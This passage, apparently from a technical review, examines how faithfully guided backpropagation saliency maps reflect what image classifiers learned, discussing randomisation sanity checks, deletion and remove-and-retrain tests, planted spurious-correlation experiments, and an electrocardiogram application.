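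$$\mathrm{CSC}_l = \frac{r_l(v_1)\cdot r_l(v_2)}{\lVert r_l(v_1)\rVert\,\lVert r_l(v_2)\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the two signals differ only in strength, so guided backpropagation's median of at least 0.99 is close to complete convergence.

Their proof that signals converge under the $z^+$ rule uses a theorem that long products of matrices with no negative entries approach a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit, and that this limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

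The reason is easiest to see if we treat relevance as a fixed amount that each unit divides among the units below it, so that every column of the matrix adds up to 1. Two columns are at right angles only if their units send relevance to entirely different units below. If any two units in the same layer send at least half of their relevance to the same units below, and this holds in every layer, the difference between two starting signals at least halves with each layer, so at most 1/32,768 of it remains after 15 layers.

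The theorem is too general as stated, because its conclusion isn't guaranteed unless the column totals are fixed. The matrix with columns (3, 0, 1, 1), (0, 3, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) meets the stated conditions, but when it is repeatedly multiplied by itself, its first two columns settle into different directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.67. The theorem still holds for the $z^+$ rule, which keeps the totals fixed. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices the same sizes as VGG-16's layers, the columns matched to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

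The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation. Besides being nonlinear, the guided rule keeps the negative weights, so its matrices have negative entries.

A small network shows that the guided signals need not converge. Every layer has three ReLU units without biases, and the weights from the layer below are (1, −2, 1) for unit 1, (−2, 1, 1) for unit 2 and (1, 1, 0) for unit 3. With activations of (1, 1, 2), each layer reproduces the activations of the one below, and every unit is on. The table compares a backward pass that starts from unit 1 with one that starts from unit 2:

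| Similarity after this many layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^+$ rule | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Under the $z^+$ rule, the two signals are practically the same after three layers. Under the guided rule, the signal from unit 1 does not reach unit 2 in any layer, because the weight of −2 outweighs the positive contributions, and the signal from unit 2 likewise does not reach unit 1. The similarity between the two signals settles at about 0.28.

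Guided signals converge in wide dense layers with random weights, but much more slowly than relevance under the $z^+$ rule. The gap between their similarity and 1 shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of layers, so two unrelated signals would have to pass through nearly 60 ReLU layers to reach a similarity of 0.99, and VGG-16 has only 15. Neither calculation therefore fully explains the high similarity that Sixt and colleagues measured in trained networks.

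DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other as they pass through a layer's weights. This exchange seems to prevent convergence, since DeepLIFT's signals also converged when Sixt and colleagues removed it. Giving more weight to negative relevance in layer-wise relevance propagation also reduced convergence on VGG-16, but made the maps noisier. Cancellation between positive and negative signals makes a map depend on the later layers, but it also makes the map look noisy. The step that gives guided maps their clean look therefore probably also removes much of their dependence on those layers.

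### Training on shuffled labels

In the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images to break the link between image and label. They trained a network on the shuffled data until it assigned more than 95% of the training images to their shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network could fit the shuffled labels only by memorising them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

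They illustrate the test's purpose with CT scans. If someone assigned diagnoses to the scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations could not have shown how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the gradient maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM heatmaps became more disconnected. The guided map also changed visibly, but for an image of the digit 0 it still gave positive values to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a viewer could mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

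The shuffled-label test is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than the parameter test. The background of an MNIST image is blank, so a network that memorises shuffled labels can tell the images apart only by their strokes. A correct map of that network would probably cover the digit too. The maps also changed visibly, which is evidence against the claim that they are independent of the training data. Training on shuffled labels can alter every layer, including the early ones that shape the guided map, so the test doesn't isolate the layers that have little effect on the map.

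### What randomising from the top leaves intact

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* makes the most detailed case against the parameter test. One of its objections is a proof that uncorrelated noise gets the best possible expected similarity score on rank correlation and average squared difference, as it does on SSIM, as long as the maps are not negatively correlated. Switching between these measures therefore doesn't solve the problem.

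This makes the gradient's lower similarity score weaker evidence that the gradient is better than guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation's high score still counts against it, because noise cannot produce a high score.

Another objection is that even a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers change. Suppose a photograph shows a man with a fish in front of a lake, and the trained lower layers do not respond to the surface of the lake. The output of the layers above cannot depend on that surface, whether those layers are trained or random, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank in both cases.

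The paper adds that strong activations tend to stay important. Suppose a unit in a random layer receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, each large one at least $K$ times as big as any small one, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large activations contribute a positive amount in total, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

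For $K = 10$ and equal numbers of large and small activations, this is about 3%. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is about 9%. The regions that strongly activate the last trained layer therefore usually also dominate the random network's output.

The argument extends from activations to maps only if the method also gives more weight to inputs that contribute more. The paper proves this property for gradient times input, Shapley values and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not for guided backpropagation, which lacks it. For example, an input with a value of 10 and a weight of 1 contributes 10 to a unit, and an input with a value of 1 and a weight of 2 contributes 2, but guided backpropagation gives them signals in the ratio 1 to 2. The argument therefore explains why a faithful map would change less than one might expect, but not why the guided map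 changes so little.

It also doesn't justify a map that stays nearly identical. Suppose a strongly active unit responds to a carpet and lowers the score for "cat". Replacing the last layer with a random one may make the same unit raise the score instead. A faithful map would still mark the carpet, but with the opposite sign. An SSIM close to 1 means that the two maps can differ little in this way.

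Skip connections raise a similar problem. When the researchers randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values, because much of the signal had bypassed the layer. If the output stays similar, the explanation should too. This is a good reason not to rely on single-layer randomisation in residual networks, but it cannot explain the results on VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

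The paper accepts that changing the parameters should change the explanation. It recommends using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no check for an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Guided backpropagation still does badly on such a check when only the later layers change. The main evidence in its favor comes from a different kind of test, in which covering the regions marked by guided maps affected the network's output more than covering those marked by gradient maps.

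### Tasks on which a random network looks in the right place

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the result depends on the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit, correct maps of both the random and the trained network cover it, so the maps can be alike even if the method is sensitive to the network. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of this problem, because most show a single object near the centre.

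In statistical terms, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to test the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the maps across several tasks. If $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network, the average effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big),$$

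where $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to task $t$.

They designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network does. In one task, they erased the bottom half of each digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the erasure. For an intact digit, the trained network's guided map clearly differed from a random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both were 99% accurate, and each network's guided map highlighted the object it was trained to name.

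They also paired small ImageNet pictures, combining one from a group of five classes, such as espresso or banana, with one from a second group, such as baboon or payphone. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group, which could be on either side. They retrained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. For a pair showing an espresso and a baboon, the retrained network's guided map marked only the espresso. Maps from a random ResNet-18, and from one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs, marked both pictures.

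These examples are good evidence that the guided map can depend on what a network has learned. They do not show that it depends on the later layers, since the networks in each comparison may also differ in their early layers. Training on the pairs may have made the convolutional layers respond less to baboons, and guided maps are already known to reflect such changes. Retraining only ResNet-18's last layer on the pairs would separate the two possibilities. If the map still marked both pictures, it would not reflect what that layer had learned about choosing between them.

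Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and a method passes their version of the test if its map changes on at least some of the tasks. They acknowledge that this requirement may be too weak to tell methods apart, since the gradient and guided backpropagation both pass. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes from their work that a failed test shows only that an untrained architecture is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation for some combinations of method and task, not that the method is generally insensitive to the weights. This corrects the claim that the maps are completely independent of what the network learned, but doesn't change the evidence about later layers.

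### Changes to the test

Some methods fail the original test because they multiply the gradient by the input, so the image appears in the map whatever the weights are. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared Integrated Gradients with and without this multiplication on an Inception network. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of randomisation onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with it. For text, both versions were sensitive to the weights.

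This explanation does not apply to guided backpropagation, which never multiplies by the input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail for other reasons, and cite the analysis by Sixt and colleagues. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues removed the multiplication in their experiments, every method that left the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to the weights, and so was DeepLIFT.

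Hedström and colleagues proposed a revised test in 2024 that avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses one version of it to evaluate explanations of satellite and aerial images. The test computes the complexity $\xi$ of the map for the trained network $f$ and for a fully random network $f_R$, then takes the relative increase:

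$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(f_R)-\xi(f)}{\xi(f)}.$$

If the complexity rises from 5 to 6, for example, the score is 0.2. Guided backpropagation could do well on this test. A trained VGG-16's guided map leaves out background that appears in a random network's map, so the random network's map is probably more complex. But this test again compares two networks that differ in every layer, so a good score would be little evidence that the map depends on what the later layers learned.

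Randomising from the bottom up has the same limitation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* suggests this order because it destroys the strong activations that survive randomisation from the top. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) runs the test in both directions and one layer at a time. A bottom-up test replaces the first-layer filters first, which should change a guided map immediately. Guided backpropagation could pass from the bottom and fail from the top, because the early layers affect the map and the later ones hardly do.

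*Playing the network backward* suggests comparing the backward calculations instead of the finished maps. It treats a backward pass as a probability distribution over routes from the output to the pixels. It computes the Hellinger distance between two such distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no route in common. Under cascading randomisation, this distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their maps looked alike.

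The paper shows this for the routes of gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, but not for guided backpropagation. Even if it held for guided backpropagation too, the map would be no more informative. Suppose a trained network sends all the relevance for a cat's ear through one hidden unit, and a randomised network sends it through another. The distance between the two calculations is 1, but both maps show the same ear, so someone who sees only the maps cannot tell which network was trained.

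## Whether the marked pixels matter to the prediction

A guided map can be nearly the same for every class and still mark pixels that the prediction depends on. If a network recognises a dog by its outline, a map that traces the outline marks the right pixels, regardless of how the map was produced. Researchers test whether the marked pixels matter by changing them to see how the output changes, or by training a network for which they already know what evidence it uses.

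### Deleting pixels

A deletion test ranks an image's pixels by their value in the map, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a constant colour, and records the class score as the share of replaced pixels grows. The faster the score falls, the better the map is rated. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Researchers usually report the area under the score curve.

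The results for guided backpropagation are mixed. Its maps did better than gradient maps when researchers covered the marked regions, but they matched occlusion maps less closely than Grad-CAM heatmaps did.

Deletion tests also have a serious flaw, because a photograph with many of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether the score fell because the image lost important features or because the removal introduced noise. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced a trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information,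 so most of the fall came from the images' unfamiliar look.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, found consistent trends in their deletion tests whether they replaced pixels with black, blur or noise. This suggests that a comparison of methods need not depend on the replacement, but blurred or noisy patches, like black ones, are still unlike the images the network was trained on.

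### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the network after the removal, in a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images and draw a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new ResNet-50 from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
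4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

If the marked pixels contain information that the other pixels lack, the new networks should be much less accurate. Two rankings that ignore the network serve as controls. One is random, and the other comes from a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. The table gives the accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, where lower is better for the map:

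| Ranking | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 71.02 | 69.13 | 67.06 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 72.89 | 71.94 | 71.61 | 70.56 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 72.22 | 70.97 | 70.72 | 66.75 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.91 | 71.18 | 71.48 | 70.38 |
| Guided, squared and averaged over 15 noisy copies | 69.74 | 60.56 | 52.21 | 34.98 | 15.53 |

At removal levels of 30% and above, removing the pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. The results were similar on two other datasets, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). Hooker and colleagues write that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random at every level. But in their figures, guided backpropagation did better than random by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points on all three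 datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed.

### Both ends of the ranking

The figures for guided backpropagation have an odd feature. On Birdsnap, accuracy rose from 55.47% to 59.76% as the share of removed pixels went from 50% to 90%. A second experiment by Hooker and colleagues helps to explain this. They kept the highest-ranked pixels, replaced all the others, and retrained. The table sets the result for 10% of pixels kept beside the result for 90% removed, which leaves only the lowest-ranked 10%:

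| Pixels left in the image | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Highest 10% of the guided map | 71.03 | 62.59 | 77.31 |
| Lowest 10% of the guided map | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Random 10% | 63.60 | 37.24 | 68.13 |

The top and the bottom of the ranking are almost equally informative, and both are far more informative than random pixels. This is probably because the ranking used signed values. In the guided map (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0), for example, a signed ranking puts the fourth pixel first and the third pixel last, with the blank pixels in between, although the two are opposite sides of the same edge. Keeping the pixels at either end of such a ranking therefore keeps the outlines.

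Ranking by squared values puts both sides of the edge at the top. Squaring made all three methods slightly better than random and helped guided backpropagation in particular. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the size of a value may be a better indicator of importance than its sign. The poor result in the main test is therefore good evidence against reading the signed values of a guided map as a ranking of importance, but weaker evidence that the map marks useless pixels.

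The large improvement came from squaring the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image and averaging the squares. With this averaging, guided backpropagation was among the best methods on Birdsnap, where accuracy fell to 5.21% when 90% of the pixels were removed. On ImageNet, gradient maps averaged in the same way did better. Hooker and colleagues could not say why the averaging helps so much. They noticed that removing the pixels marked by the averaged maps took out whole objects, whereas the pixels marked by the other maps were spread more widely over the image.

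### What retraining measures

Retraining produces a different network from the one used to make the map. According to *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a method for explaining the choice between two classes, deleting pixels tests one particular model, whereas retraining is more an indicator of whether a map finds the key features of the dataset.

A small example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a network has to recover a signal $s$ from three inputs that share the same noise $n$:

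$$x_1 = 2s+n, \qquad x_2 = s+n, \qquad x_3 = n.$$

One solution is $(x_1-x_3)/2$, which equals $s$. Setting $x_3$ to zero changes the output to $s+n/2$, so a deletion test correctly shows that $x_3$ matters to this network. A new network trained without $x_3$ can still compute $s$ exactly, as $x_1-x_2$, so a retraining test shows that $x_3$ doesn't matter. A map that marked $x_3$ would be faithful to the first network, but marking $x_3$ wouldn't improve the map's score on the retraining test.

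Hooker and colleagues demonstrate their test on data with 16 inputs that share noise, only four of which contain information about the label. When they deleted the 12 uninformative inputs first, accuracy fell quickly unless they retrained the model, in which case it did not fall. They treat the fall as an error caused by testing without retraining. But the original model probably used the 12 inputs to cancel the noise. If so, accuracy fell partly because the model depended on them.

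Retraining also lets the new network use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. This weakness matters for sharp maps because pixels removed using a guided map form thin lines along the object's edges, so the altered image still shows its outline in a uniform colour. The pixels beside each line also remain, and they usually resemble the removed ones. The edge filter should have the same problem, and it too did worse than random removal on ImageNet.

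Smooth maps avoid this because removing the pixels they mark takes out whole areas. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the retraining test on CIFAR-10. With guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. It fell much earlier with Grad-CAM and three methods that search for important regions. The researchers suspected that smoothness gave Grad-CAM a slight advantage over their own method. When they blurred their maps, the two methods performed about equally.

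*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* reports a similar ranking on CIFAR-10. Guided backpropagation and RectGrad performed similarly, and Grad-CAM did significantly better than both. Guided backpropagation therefore ranks low consistently across studies, but this may be partly because of how finely its maps are drawn rather than where their bright pixels lie.

### Networks with a known flaw

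Another approach is to give a network a flaw on purpose, so that a correct map is known in advance. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network still gave the expected answer 97% of the time when shown only the skies and bamboo. It had learned to use the background, so a correct map should mark the background.

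The researchers compared the maps of 190 images with a mask that was bright on the background and dark on the animal. The average structural similarity (SSIM) to this mask was 0.58 for guided maps and 0.62 for gradient maps. They also used a more lenient mask, which weighted the background by the same method's map of the background alone. With this mask, guided maps scored 0.82 and gradient maps 0.83, and all 15 methods scored at least 0.78. They concluded that the methods can reveal a model's reliance on the background.

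The lenient mask is a weak test of guided backpropagation, because an edge detector would probably score well on it too. A bamboo forest is full of edges, and most stay the same when the dog is removed, so an edge detector would draw them both times.

The two masks also rank some methods in opposite ways. The squared and averaged gradient and a similar method, VarGrad, scored below 0.08 with the plain mask but 0.89 and 0.98 with the lenient one. These two methods also did best in the retraining test. Squaring concentrates a map in a few pixels, so the map probably doesn't resemble a mask that is evenly bright over the whole background.

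Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, then compared each mislabelled image's map with the same image's map from a network trained on the correct label. The two maps were similar for every method (SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99), so none of the maps would help someone find a wrong label.

They also explained pictures of clothing with networks trained on other data, which simulates a model used on the wrong kind of input. The table compares these maps with the maps from a network trained on clothing:

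| Network trained on | SSIM, guided | SSIM, gradient | Rank correlation, guided | Rank correlation, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.25 | −0.002 |

The paper's summary, that the maps look alike but rank the pixels differently, is accurate for the gradient. It is much less accurate for guided backpropagation, whose maps of a shirt kept a correlation of 0.51 when the network had been trained only on digits.

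### False alarms

The results for birds and dogs don't show whether a map would mark the background even if the network ignored it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands labelled by stage of bone development, X-rays of knees labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs. They inserted a hospital tag with the letters "MGH" into the training images of one class.

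To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the tagged class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for any of the artefacts they tested. The table gives the average SSIM for guided maps, with the value for gradient maps in brackets:

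| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map with a mask of the tag | 0.81 (0.65) | 0.76 (0.51) | 0.88 (0.71) |
| Normal network's map with a mask of the tag | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.63 (0.42) | 0.81 (0.76) |
| The two networks' maps, image with the tag | 0.68 (0.51) | 0.69 (0.46) | 0.73 (0.59) |
| The two networks' maps, image without the tag | 0.75 (0.37) | 0.66 (0.32) | 0.64 (0.42) |

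Guided backpropagation had the highest score of the four methods tested in every cell. When the network used the tag (top row), its maps came closest to marking only the tag. But its maps also matched the tag most closely when the network ignored it (second row), so it produced the most false alarms. These false alarms are expected if the method recovers the input, because printed letters have sharp edges.

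The guided maps matched the tag less closely for the normal network, by 0.20 on hands, 0.13 on knees and 0.07 on dogs. Each drop was larger than the gradient's. But someone checking a model has only one network, and its score alone doesn't show whether it relies on the tag. The guided maps scored 0.81 both for a network that relied on the tag in the hand X-rays and for one that ignored it in the dog photographs.

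The last row shows the results for a simulated user who does not know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. The guided maps of the two networks were too similar to raise suspicion. The gradient's lower SSIM values do not show that it is a better detector, because noisy maps have a low SSIM anyway. The paper concludes that none of the methods reveals an unknown flaw of this kind.

All four methods also performed poorly when the artefact was a blurred background instead of a tag. Guided backpropagation is poorly suited to this case because its maps are made of edges, which blurring removes. If a network relies on the absence of detail in an area, the map leaves that area blank.

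### What people concluded from the maps

Both studies also tested people, but neither showed them guided maps. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and one of three kinds of map (gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients), then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. Normal networks received median ratings of 3 or 4. Networks that relied on the background received median ratings of 2 or 3, and some participants still recommended them. Networks trained on wrong labels received median ratings of 1 or 2, but participants mostly based these ratings on the predictions rather than the maps.

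The 2022 study had 200 participants, some of whom learned beforehand which artefacts a network might rely on. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a spurious network a median rating of 3 out of 5, with or without this warning. The only group that clearly rejected the spurious network had the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user specifies, such as the tag.

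These results probably apply to guided maps too, which gave more false alarms than SmoothGrad. The sharpness of guided maps might make people more confident, but neither study measured that. Someone who already suspects a tag can test it without a map by pasting it onto other images and counting how many predictions change, as the researchers did to sort their networks.

### Electrocardiograms

Guided backpropagation is still used in medicine. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* applies it to a heart condition in which an extra electrical pathway activates the ventricles, the heart's main chambers, too early. On an electrocardiogram, the early activation changes the QRS complex, the large, sharp deflection that the ventricles produce, and adds a slurred start called the delta wave. A network used recordings from 12 leads,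 which measure the heart's activity from different angles, to identify which of 24 regions contained the pathway. The 8,842 recordings came from a computer model of one healthy person's heart, and the network was 95.03% accurate.

The maps marked the QRS complex and the delta wave. For pathways in the right ventricle, they concentrated on leads V1 and V2, which fits how the electrical signal spreads there. The researcher who had generated the recordings checked the maps by eye. The study concludes from this agreement that the network uses physiologically meaningful features.

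Much of this agreement was unavoidable, because the researchers had cut every recording down to the 200 milliseconds around the QRS complex before training. The network could not use anything outside that window, and the maps could not mark anything outside it. Within the window, a map that only redrew the steep parts of the curve would also have traced the QRS complex.

The choice of leads is more informative, but it doesn't settle the question either. The study ranked the leads by adding up the absolute values of the Guided Grad-CAM maps in each lead and dividing by the total over all 12. V2 came first, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL. An earlier analysis of the same simulated recordings also found that V2 was the most sensitive to the pathway's position. But that analysis measured how much the recordings themselves vary with the position, and a map that followed the input would change with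 them too. According to the study, V2 may also stand out partly because of how this one person's heart and electrodes were positioned.

The network suits the method better than VGG-16 does in having only three ReLU layers, which give the signals for different classes less chance to converge. Its guided maps may therefore depend more on the class. Comparing the maps of two regions for the same recording would test this.

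The study suggests training smaller networks on only the most important leads, which would also test the lead ranking directly. If these networks were clearly more accurate than networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen leads, the ranking would have support that does not depend on how the maps look. Even then, the result would show which leads contain information about the pathway, but not which ones the original network used.

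### Which test fits which use

Recent benchmarks have moved from single pixels towards regions and comparisons between classes. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an image into 64 regions, search directly for the ones that preserve the prediction, and score the results with insertion and deletion curves. The baselines they list for image classifiers include the plain gradient but not guided backpropagation. On a 224-by-224 image, each region would cover 784 pixels on average, too coarse to register the fine detail of a guided backpropagation map.

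Elisha and colleagues argue that a test has to match the user's question. They class guided backpropagation as a method that answers "Why this class?" and not "Why this class and not that one?". For the second question, they propose a deletion test that follows two probabilities at once. If a map is meant to explain why the network chose class $A$ over class $B$, and $x_\alpha$ is the image without the highest-ranked share $\alpha$ of its pixels, the score is the area under the curve of

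$$f_B(x_\alpha)-f_A(x_\alpha),$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two probabilities. A good map removes the evidence for $A$ and leaves the evidence for $B$, so the difference rises. If a method ranks the pixels identically for both classes, exchanging $A$ and $B$ only reverses the sign of the score. Guided backpropagation comes close to this in VGG-16, so it could not do well both on "Why a sports car and not a convertible?" and on the opposite question.

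Someone who wants to know what pattern excites an early or middle unit needs to cover the marked pixels and check whether that unit's activation falls, as Zeiler and Fergus did for the deconvnet. The retraining and hospital-tag experiments measured class predictions instead, so guided backpropagation's poor results there are weak evidence against this use.

If a map is meant only to illustrate a region that other evidence has already identified, showing the region clearly is enough. The high scores for the hospital tag are relevant to this use because the researchers already knew that the network relied on the tag.

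Finding faults in a network is the most demanding use of the maps, because missed faults and false alarms both cause problems. It requires comparing the network with one known to be free of the fault. On the dog photographs, the values were 0.88 for the faulty network and 0.81 for the sound one.
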